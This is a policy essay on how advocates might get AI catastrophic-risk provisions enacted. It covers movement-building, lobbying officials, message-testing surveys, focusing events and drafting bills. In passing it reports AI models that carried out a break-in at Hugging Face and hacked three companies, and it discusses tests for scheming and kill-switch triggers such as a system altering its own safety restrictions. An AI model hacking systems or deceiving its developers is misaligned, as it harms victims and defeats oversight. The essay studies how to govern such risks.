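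A rule can also stay in force while officials ignore its purpose. The FRONTIER Act treats a model's risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by its probability. If a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent would therefore accept a model that an official who puts it at 1 per cent would reject. The under secretary created by the bill could also raise the compute and revenue thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them.

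Even so, people also abandon rules whose purpose they fully accept. Anthropic understood catastrophic risk as well as any company when it dropped its pledge to pause. In 2024, Colorado passed a law openly aimed at discrimination by AI systems, and two years later it replaced that law with a much weaker one, as *Free to Build* describes.

Defenders of imperfect rules reply that a law creates staff, budgets and habits that remain after the political mood changes. The government's testing centre, for example, survived a change of name and purpose in 2025 and still works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A later government that cared about scheming would have experts and contacts to start from, although the centre's work on loss of control has not lasted as well as the centre itself.

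A weak law can also become a step towards a stronger one. California dropped outside audits from its rules, but Illinois lawmakers included them in a 2026 law that otherwise resembled California's. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would earn money from their reviews, so the requirement would create a small constituency with a commercial reason to defend it.

Reporting and auditing requirements should therefore remain more effective than emergency powers under a commerce secretary who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. Audits happen every year whatever the secretary believes, but a suspension power protects people only if the secretary uses it.

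### What each strategy can carry

| Provision | With a second justification | Through a bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of internal deployment | Access rules that civil-liberties groups want, and reports of harm to outsiders | Risk reports, audits and disclosure of deceptive behaviour |
| Tests for loss of control and scheming | Tests of reliability, hacking and help with weapons | A duty to follow a published testing plan, which may include scheming |
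| Limits on automated AI research | Very little | Disclosure and audits, which Trahan's rewrite would add |
| Compute-triggered licences | Review of models that could help an attacker | A compute threshold for reporting duties, without a power to refuse |
| Capacity to pause | Chip location checks and off switches | A short suspension in an emergency |

Oversight of internal deployment is the best candidate for either strategy, and a bargain could get most of it enacted. A second justification can win support for some of the equipment needed to pause training, and a bargain can secure a narrow legal power to do so, but neither provides a reason to keep training halted for years.

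A company will accept new provisions in exchange for pre-emption only if they cost it no more than the state laws do. If separate state rules cost a company $50 million a year, it might accept audits that cost $20 million, but not a licence that could delay a new model and lose it $500 million in sales, or a cap on the research that produces its next model. A licence or cap like this can pass only over the companies' opposition, with votes from legislators who think the danger justifies the cost.

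## Persuading the public and officials of catastrophic risk

Advocates have to change what people believe about the danger if they want legislators to vote for a licence or a research cap over the companies' objections. Some try to persuade millions of voters and hope that politicians will follow. Others focus on the few hundred officials who write and enforce the rules.

### The case for a mass movement

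Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in a 2023 article for TIME that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected every human being to die soon afterwards. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. The case for such a halt rests on catastrophic risk, so a campaign for it has to talk about extinction and persuade people of the danger.

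Yudkowsky's circle treated persuading the public as a distraction for decades, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general audience, and Soares toured with the book. In February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, seven months before he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The meeting may have influenced the bill, but Sanders already had his own reasons to distrust technology billionaires.

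Protests over catastrophic AI risk have been small so far. One outside Anthropic's office in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February. Around the same time, a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes less effort than joining a march, but the petition had a much smaller population to draw on.

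Transformer argues that the movement should therefore recruit people through the AI problems they already have. In its hypothetical example, a father in Ohio is uneasy about AI at his office, his teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. John Sherman, a former television producer who began campaigning after reading Yudkowsky's article, would approach the whole family. His main concern is extinction, but he thinks advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

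Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety advocates need allies with power of their own, such as workers and organised voters, because AI companies will always have more money than they do. He also says that Congress will legislate on AI in some form, and that the groups that take part will shape the result.

A coalition like this would be much larger than the present movement. But McCoy also says the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. If so, their organisers will expect results on those issues first.

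### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht worries about this danger, among others, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which he wrote shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He gives three reasons why a popular movement would be a poor tool for AI safety.

The first is that useful technical demands change faster than a movement can. People join for a specific aim and often treat a change of aim as a betrayal. Brexit supporters would have done so if their leaders had switched to another cause. Leicht says that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. A year later, the Sanders–Casar bill proposed to pause training above 10²⁵ operations.

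That is some evidence for Leicht, but it also shows that his argument affects some demands more than others. Supporters of a broad halt may not mind that an old threshold now covers many more models. A rule on tests for scheming would suffer much more from going out of date, because models can learn to recognise a test. Regulators then need a new one, and very few people will march to demand it.

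The second reason is that victories are hard to see. Nobody can count a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and, if seat belts don't reduce them enough, move on to speed limits without losing their supporters. Some apparent victories may make things worse. If protests persuaded a company to stop releasing its strongest models and use them only internally, the public would think the company had backed down, while it carried on with less scrutiny. A movement could treat new laws as victories instead, but it would then need experts to tell it which laws were worth having.

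Third, the founders can't steer a movement once it has grown. Many members would join out of anger at technology companies, and when the leaders had no simple answer to what people should demand, opponents of data centres or big business would offer one. Safety groups had a similar difficulty with the Great American AI Act, when most of their allies would not accept any deal on pre-emption.

Leicht also thinks a movement could damage existing support for AI safety. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, and he attributes this partly to opposition that politicians took to be spontaneous. If wealthy donors had visibly organised the opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as artificial. According to Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen already calls communication about AI risk "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

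Extreme supporters are another danger. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates as long as the public can tell the two apart, but Leicht doubts that people could do so when the same donors fund both. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man had written about extinction risk from AI and had reportedly posted in the public chat forum of PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Sherman lost a job at the Center for AI Safety within about two weeks of starting, after clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the language.

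Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the attack. It argues that people with no political outlet for their fear are more likely to turn violent, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. One arrest is too little evidence to show which lesson is right.

Leicht would prefer several narrow organisations that each represent a real group. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups are harder to capture, and nobody blames them for a manifesto written by someone they have no connection to. But artists would campaign on copyright and unions on labour issues, so the five provisions would still depend on experts who have little voter support.

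### Segerie's stages

The second form of persuasion is aimed at far fewer people. CeSIA head Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who counted the submissions to the UN in his essay on political will, wants to reach the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs he thinks will decide what governments do.

Segerie describes a series of numbered levels. An official reaches Level 0 after a first real conversation about the danger. A member of Congress who has discussed it in public is at Level 0 or 1, and one who champions a bill is at about Level 3. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached even Level 0. Nobody had put the argument to them, so they had not rejected it.

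One meeting rarely persuades an official. Segerie cites David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's research on deep canvassing, in which volunteers have ten-minute personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps. These conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 53rd. He concludes that half an hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, will achieve almost nothing alone. Officials need to hear the same message several times from people who don't work together.

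Meeting 1,000 officials ten times each would be manageable. By Segerie's figures, about 100 people in AI governance do advocacy rather than research, so each would need to hold 100 of the 10,000 meetings, or about two a week for a year. In practice, they work in different countries and can't all get appointments, but compared with these 1,000 officials, a mass movement would have to reach many thousands of times as many people.

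Segerie would also explain the danger to officials rather than just recommend a rule, so that they could defend the rule when it became inconvenient. A second justification or a bargain does not help them understand the danger.

Officials who have heard the argument may still reject it. Dean Ball reported after the AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI slightly discreditable and associate it with American ambitions. Segerie found that Anthropic's Mythos model helped him raise cybersecurity with ministers' staff, but the staff went no further and asked whether the rest was hype. Speaking plainly also puts CeSIA's access at risk, since technical and diplomatic bodies invite it partly because it doesn't look like a campaign group. Segerie's answer is to have some organisations speak plainly and others work with those bodies.

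### Counting converts

Segerie reports that about 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number roughly doubles every five and a half months. An earlier count of 39 was bipartisan, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats.

The count can't have doubled every five and a half months for the whole period. If the initial handful was five members, growth to 40 took three doublings in about three and a half years, or one every 14 months. At the faster rate, five members would have become more than 800, but Congress has only 535. The faster rate must describe a shorter, more recent period, and a forecast based on it would soon exceed the size of Congress.

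The figures come from a tracker run by AIPN, an advocacy group, and they count statements. A member can mention loss of control at a hearing and later vote against every bill on the subject, because supporting a bill, unlike making a statement, may lose them donations. Segerie put only about three members at Level 3, apparently Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders. A generous count would now add Casar, Khanna, Lieu, Moran, Obernolte and Trahan, whose bills all appeared between July and September. The total of nine represents fast growth, but four of them introduced their bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so patient lobbying can't explain all of the growth.

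The campaign group ControlAI has published its method for lobbying legislators and used it in several countries. In Britain, a team of three persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. In Canada, one employee, Samuel Buteau, got a cross-party group of MPs to sign a statement, and Segerie credits him with triggering parliamentary hearings on the risk from superintelligence.

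These are large results for so few people, and they are evidence that politicians will discuss extinction. But they are reported mainly by advocates who want to show that advocacy works. The UK Parliament's two houses have around 1,400 members, so 100 supporters are a small minority, and the government's promised AI bill has stalled despite their support. A hearing is worth more than a signature because it puts evidence on record and forces members to prepare, but neither legally requires companies to do anything.

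Segerie also suggests appealing to employees of AI companies, more than 1,300 of whom signed the July letter on pacing. Chief executives can get meetings with heads of state, and their staff can press them to speak more candidly there.

### Which messages move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed American test of what campaigns should talk about if they do address the public. In October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 people using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time seeing four randomly chosen messages and picking the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

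This technique is called maximum difference scaling. A message's score rises each time someone picks it as best and falls each time someone picks it as worst, so a score near zero means it was picked as best about as often as worst. The method stops people from calling everything important, a common problem in surveys that ask for ratings out of ten.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. Existential risk came last, behind inequality and mental health. The paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

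This ranking doesn't show how well any message works, because the test had no control group that saw no message. All six themes could have persuaded people to act, and one would still have come last. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of what a campaigner could say about it. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The weapons messages also concern a catastrophic risk, and they appealed mainly to Trump voters and older people. The result is therefore evidence against talking about extinction, and much weaker evidence against talking about catastrophic risk in general.

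Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but a person who expects the first four months' gain to repeat will predict only fourfold growth. Finally, people remember dangers better if they can connect them with their own lives, which is easier with a lonely teenager than with a superintelligence. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers concede that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI.

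A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had a stronger design. The Lab had described its plans in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for split-sample experiments that would measure real actions as well as intentions. It registered the trial in advance and reported the results in March 2026. The 3,467 adults who took part read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

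Extinction came last in both countries, so that finding is fairly solid. The results for jobs are less consistent, since jobs led in the American test but did only moderately well in Britain. Focus groups in the American research may explain the difference. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

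Average responses to a message can still mislead someone who wants to build a constituency. Suppose a message about children leads 10 per cent of people to sign a petition and do nothing more, while a message about extinction puts off most of its audience but leads one person in a thousand to volunteer every weekend. The first would score higher in any message test, but the second might produce the better campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that warnings of mortal danger recruited the existing AI safety community, though they think its members are unusual.

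Little evidence supports the common fear that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, such warnings raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that participants remained more worried about the present harms.

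### A disputed fall in concern

Some campaigners argue that warnings of catastrophe have backfired. They cite a finding by the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

The claim that concern has halved in two years is at best unconfirmed, and campaigners shouldn't build a strategy on it. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, but only in June 2025, so any two-year comparison has to use an earlier poll, perhaps with different wording. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite that survey among others as evidence that concern about loss of control is instead holding steady at around 60 per cent, though they mention other polls that suggest concern about AI harms is declining.

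The survey gives better evidence of people's other worries. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 per cent about jobs, while only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Seismic also looked for people who were both concerned and politically active. The larger of its two priority groups, which it calls World Guardians, represents about 31 million people across the five countries. They vote, sign petitions and tend to distrust AI developers, and 60 per cent think there is too little regulation.

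### From concern to a particular provision

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure to address everyday harms will extend to catastrophic ones. A campaign about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, and officials could later use the same measures against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to the way separate complaints about air, wildlife and energy became one environmental agenda, but they acknowledge that the campaign might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

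Even the full list would leave out most of the five provisions. A test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't show whether a model deceives its developer, and parents who had won the self-harm test would have no obvious reason to demand one for deception. None of the four measures would limit automated research or halt a training run. A message can therefore make people much more worried about AI without increasing support for a scheming test or a pause.

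An experiment could test which concerns lead people to support particular measures. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about jobs, children, loss of control, extinction or an unrelated subject. They would then describe several measures, including their drawbacks, and ask everyone which they supported. The measures might include testing for scheming before a company uses a model internally, a pause that delays new medicines, and ordinary incident reporting for comparison. Participants could also send their representative a real letter about one of the measures, and the researchers would question them again a month later.

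It would need to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 60 to 65 per cent, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470 people

so five groups would need about 7,300. That is twice the size of the British trial, though still affordable for a large foundation.

No published experiment seems to compare these messages by their effect on support for scheming tests. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes the closest experiment on a pause, an Oxford master's project that gave 1,200 Americans messages about existential risk in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone and compared them with a control group. All three tones raised support for regulation, and hope raised it most because it also made people think regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

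Warnings of extinction can raise support for a pause, even though they do badly in tests of what makes people act. The finding also fits poorly with the idea that people shut out reminders of death. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only about 300 people, too few to measure small differences between the tones. The study didn't include messages about jobs or children, which might have done better or had no effect.

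In July and August 2026, focus groups of conservatives and liberals reacted moment by moment to scripts about AI. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants supported six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Two of these, government testing for risks and a "kill switch" for a crisis, are similar to the five provisions. The others included incident reporting, chip export controls and more local control over data centres. The six policies did not include a licence, a limit on automated research or a halt to training, so the results provide little evidence about support for the hardest provisions.

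The scripts did change beliefs about catastrophe. The first round quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second replaced the quotations with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard, and the danger no longer seemed far-fetched. Engagious gives no percentages, and the second script differed in other ways, including an open admission that the subject sounded like science fiction. But the message tests of 2025 predate any comparable example, so messages about existential risk might do better now. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement, which is closer to what a long pause requires than anything on the list of six.

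A pause needs voters who make it a priority more than it needs wider agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a survey in which 64 per cent of American adults already wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development. The Institute campaigns for a pause, and its figure appears to combine two answers given in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*: the 30 per cent who said superhuman AI should never be developed and the 34 per cent who would wait for proof of safety and control. Raising 64 per cent to 70 would change few votes in Congress while most people still choose their representatives on other issues, so the letters in the proposed experiment would measure success better than the answers.

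## Incidents and ready-drafted bills

An accident can change people's priorities faster than a campaign. It creates victims who share a grievance and can find one another, and it gives companies that sell protection a reason to lobby. Legislators may have to explain to voters why they did nothing. A constituency can form within weeks, but it may not want the provisions safety advocates had in mind.

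### Policy windows and focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why a government suddenly acts on a subject it has ignored for years. He described problems, policies and politics as three streams that usually flow separately. Officials start to treat something as a problem, often after an accident. Specialists develop policies whether or not anyone wants them yet, and discard those that seem unworkable or too expensive. Politics changes for other reasons, such as an election. When the streams meet, someone with a proposal ready can present it as the answer to the new problem while politicians are willing to listen. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window.

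Policy windows rarely stay open for long. They close when news coverage shifts to other topics, sympathetic officials leave their jobs, or people come to believe after a small measure that the government has dealt with the problem. Some open on a schedule, such as when the US Congress takes up its annual defence bill.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that harms a particular place or group or suggests that greater harm is possible. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event had more political effect if organised groups were ready to use it. Hurricanes did enormous damage, but few organised campaigners pushed for new hurricane policies. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker Exxon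 Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill law for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

### A poisoned medicine and a stolen database

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, and the Food and Drug Administration could seize this one only because the label called it an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to strengthen the agency had been stalled in Congress since 1933, although women's organisations were campaigning for it. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that manufacturers show a new drug was safe before selling it, and the bill became law in June 1938.

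Under that law, a company could sell its drug if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. That changed after a second disaster, in which thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The story reached the American public in July 1962, when Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill was in trouble. By October, Congress had passed a version that required companies to get the agency's approval and prove that their drugs worked. But Congress had dropped the parts meant to lower drug prices. Lower prices had been Kefauver's original aim, but the disaster gave nobody a new reason to support those parts of the bill.

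The theft of data from Equifax, a credit reporting company, had a much weaker effect. In September 2017 the company revealed that hackers had taken the personal details of about 147 million Americans. Congress held hearings, and two senators proposed large automatic fines, but no new regulator or general data security law followed. The main result in Congress was a 2018 law that let people freeze their credit files for free. Members already had drafts, having written data security bills for more than a decade, but they disagreed about whether a federal law should displace state ones, as they now do over AI. Most victims also never learned whether the theft had cost them anything, so they had little reason to organise.

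### From Mythos to December

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give most of the July dates in this sequence.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit flaws in software |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order asking developers for voluntary early access to new models |
| June | Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use; officials lift the controls around the end of the month |
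| 14 July | The White House announces Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws that AI discovers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible; Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing models before release |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 30–31 July | Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three companies; watchdog groups ask Congress to investigate the OpenAI attack |
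| August | Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other lawmakers demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 3–9 September | Sanders and Casar propose banning superintelligence; two House members propose the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| 13–14 September | The House speaker, Mike Johnson, says AI legislation can't be rushed; Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
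| 3 December | Nvidia's chief executive is due before a Senate committee as members try to add chip controls to the defence bill |

Casar said the companies' executives had failed to answer most of his questions in the August inquiry, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*.

Trump opposed new laws more than he opposed government intervention. The June export controls took a leading company's models off the market without a new statute. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes them as part of an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners for about two weeks at the administration's request, though a White House official then said that "no such permission is required or granted". The administration also considered an independent regulator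 for frontier models, based on the body that polices American stockbrokers. These measures left the decisions with the president or with industry, whereas a law would also bind the president's officials.

The voluntary approach had critics from the start. On the day of the June order, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office complained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order "lacks real teeth". Trump's main public argument was still competition with China.

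The congressional calendar helped the opponents. WLRN pointed out that the House had only the week of 14 September to act before it left for the election campaign. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus that week. On 16 September, exactly two months after Hugging Face reported the break-in, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) called the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut".

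The election, in which AI and data centres strongly influenced more than half of voters, partly opened another window. House members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. After an incident, the caucus will use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what happened and advise Congress. Congress had no such group ready in July, so the caucus would leave it better prepared for the next accident.

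Democrats still have to agree on who writes the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Chuck Schumer, re-elected on 1 December to lead the Senate Democrats, has not taken a position on a joint committee. His spokeswoman, quoted by WFTV, says he has promised comprehensive legislation. Trump can veto it, but Sanders still thinks the president may be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

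Kingdon's account fits these events well. In July there was a new problem and bills to address it, but the president and the House leadership were unwilling. However, the account would fit almost any failure, since one can always blame politics. A more useful prediction is that an accident should help finished proposals more than unfinished ones. The FRONTIER Act's history supports this. Its sponsors adapted it from a draft they had published in June and introduced it a week after Hugging Face reported the break-in. By mid-November, the number of co-sponsors had grown from five to 11.

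The attack also fell short of Birkland's definition because much of the public never noticed it, though it was sudden, had identifiable victims and suggested worse to come. Most participants in Engagious's focus groups that summer had not heard of it.

### Who took up the incident

Hugging Face, the most prominent victim, drew a different lesson from the attack than the safety movement did. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, said that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively, with broad access to AI for every defender". Hugging Face had used an openly available Chinese model to contain the attack. When Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Hugging Face, Microsoft and others on 27 July, it cited this as evidence that defenders need open tools. Hugging Face is thus backing a campaign for open models, which a strict licence could restrict.

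Network security companies backed the Stop Rogue AI Act. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the bill on 3 September, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, formally announced it six days later. It would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidance on controlling AI agents inside an organisation's network. According to Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), an organisation would keep a continuous inventory of its agents, check who built and runs each one, watch for behaviour outside approved limits, and be able to revoke an agent's access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents, but the guidance would be optional for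 everyone else.

The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names. Infoblox, which sells security for the domain name system, praised the bill for promoting standards built on that system. Olson would have expected this support, because each company could gain a good deal from a standard that suits its products. Two AI safety groups also back the bill.

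Palo Alto's statement calls the bill the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", so the sponsors may have renamed a bill they had already drafted. If so, the Hugging Face attack gave them a better title for it and gave people a reason to read it.

The bill might help an organisation in Hugging Face's position notice an intruder sooner. It would require little of a developer in OpenAI's position, because it covers how organisations manage the agents on their networks rather than how developers train and test models.

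### What the five provisions gained

By early December, Congress had enacted none of the five provisions. The governor of Illinois had already signed that state's law on safety plans and audits on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face's first report.

| Provision | Sponsors after the July attack | Nearest cybersecurity measure |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of internal deployment | Obernolte and Trahan, in the FRONTIER Act | Inventories of agents on an organisation's network |
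| Tests for loss of control and scheming | Warner, for testing before release in general | Tests of hacking ability |
| Limits on automated AI research | Khanna; Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed; Trahan, for disclosure and audits only | None |
| Compute-triggered licences | Sanders and Casar, for approval by a new department | Review of models that could help an attacker |
| Capacity to pause | Lieu and Moran; Obernolte and Trahan | Off switches and chip location checks |

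Some of these measures kept their original purpose. The Kill Switch Act would work through the government's cybersecurity agency, but its triggers include a system altering its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described by Crowell & Moring, would require developers to report a loss of control over agents and "unsafe recursive self-improvement" as well as dangerous hacking abilities. Both proposals treat loss of control as a problem in itself, even though a cyberattack drew attention to it.

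Limits on automated research gained sponsors, but no cybersecurity version of them emerged. A company can prevent another break-in by repairing its test environment, without slowing its research.

### The scandal that moved the chip bills

The attack did little to advance the measure that was closest to becoming law in December. In late October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for China. Within weeks, members of both parties were trying to add chip controls to the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act's location checks, which had been pending since 2025.

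Johnson, who had said in September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, supported adding chip restrictions. Nvidia's resistance also weakened. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company signalled it was open to supporting limits on exports to American adversaries.

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says Trump will probably have to sign almost anything attached to the bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the war in Iran. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 per cent.

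This is a better example of Kingdon's window than the Hugging Face attack. The bills were ready, the scandal suited their purpose, and there was a bill that the president needed. It also shows that a useful incident may have nothing to do with AI escaping control. Advocates of a pause could not have predicted this scandal, but the defence bill comes up every year, so they could prepare short clauses for it, such as a requirement that the Pentagon test models for scheming before buying them.

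### Orphaned policies

The argument for drafting bills in advance starts from a shortage of advocates. Researchers outnumber them by at least three to one, so many good proposals are "orphaned", meaning nobody presents them to anyone with the power to adopt them. The preferred remedy is to move money from research to advocacy. If funders won't do that, researchers can at least write the statutes themselves.

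A vague proposal leaves the hard decisions to a legislative aide who has no time for them. For example, a vague proposal might be to require owners of AI chips to register the chips' location with the government. A usable version would have the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on every chip of two named types. The aide can question the number three, but has something to put in a bill. Congress's drafting office can tidy up the language later.

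Drafting a bill also exposes problems that research misses. When the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed office. CAIP learned that NIST doesn't regulate and didn't want to enforce safety rules, so it concluded that the Commerce Department needed a new office, as Romney's bill proposed. The Stop Rogue AI Act assigns its work to NIST, which helps explain why the act offers guidance but sets no penalties for private companies.

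A 2025 catalogue of orphaned policies lists 11, some with quite specific gaps:

- For compulsory insurance, nobody had settled the minimum cover or what would happen if one huge claim bankrupted the insurer.
- For an international crisis hotline, nobody had decided who would staff it, or what the United States should do if China didn't answer.
- For compute monitoring, nobody had worked out who would inspect the chips, what the penalties would be, or who would pay for new hardware.
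- For an antitrust waiver, nobody had written the letter that would let AI companies discuss minimum safety standards without fear of prosecution.

Several of the catalogue's ideas have since found sponsors, though in narrower form. In July a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier AI, which is a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down. Other lawmakers have proposed letting people sue over hacks by AI agents.

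One reply to this argument is that most ideas should never be drafted. Policies probably differ enormously in value, and some that sound promising would do harm. Easier visas for AI researchers might help foreign spies, and insurance might make companies more careless. One critic who went through the 11 ideas thought only the antitrust waiver, the hotline and compute monitoring were clearly good enough to pursue. Spending months on the other eight would waste the time of scarce experts.

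Defenders of early drafting accept that the field should propose five or ten times as many ideas as it drafts. But they think proposing should be quick, and they object to the field spending five or ten times as much effort on it as on drafting. They also complain that no organisation compares the ideas and chooses which to develop. That seems right, and the two sides are close to agreeing. A small group could pick three or four proposals a year and draft only those.

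The events of 2026 modestly support this argument. When attention peaked in September, Khanna had released only a summary of his limits on automated research and the Senate negotiators had published no text, so nobody could study, amend or co-sponsor the wording. But the FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts had full texts and still did not pass, so their obstacle was political. More drafting would help most with scheming tests and research limits, neither of which appears in the catalogue.

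### Late, misread or rushed

A strategy of waiting for an accident works only if the accident is bad enough to make Congress act but mild enough to survive. The July attack did limited damage, and more than four months later Congress had passed no law in response. The poisoned medicine killed more than 100 people, and Congress passed a law about nine months later. A first AI accident on a much larger scale might be irreversible.

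Drafting a bill in advance can improve the odds that it takes effect before an irreversible accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning accident comes between zero and four years before the irreversible one, with every interval equally likely. A law that takes two years to write, pass and put into force would arrive in time in half of cases. If a ready draft saved a year, it would arrive in time in three-quarters. If there is also a one in three chance that no warning comes, the figures fall to a third and a half. Drafting can't help in the cases without a warning, which is why some advocates prefer to persuade officials beforehand.

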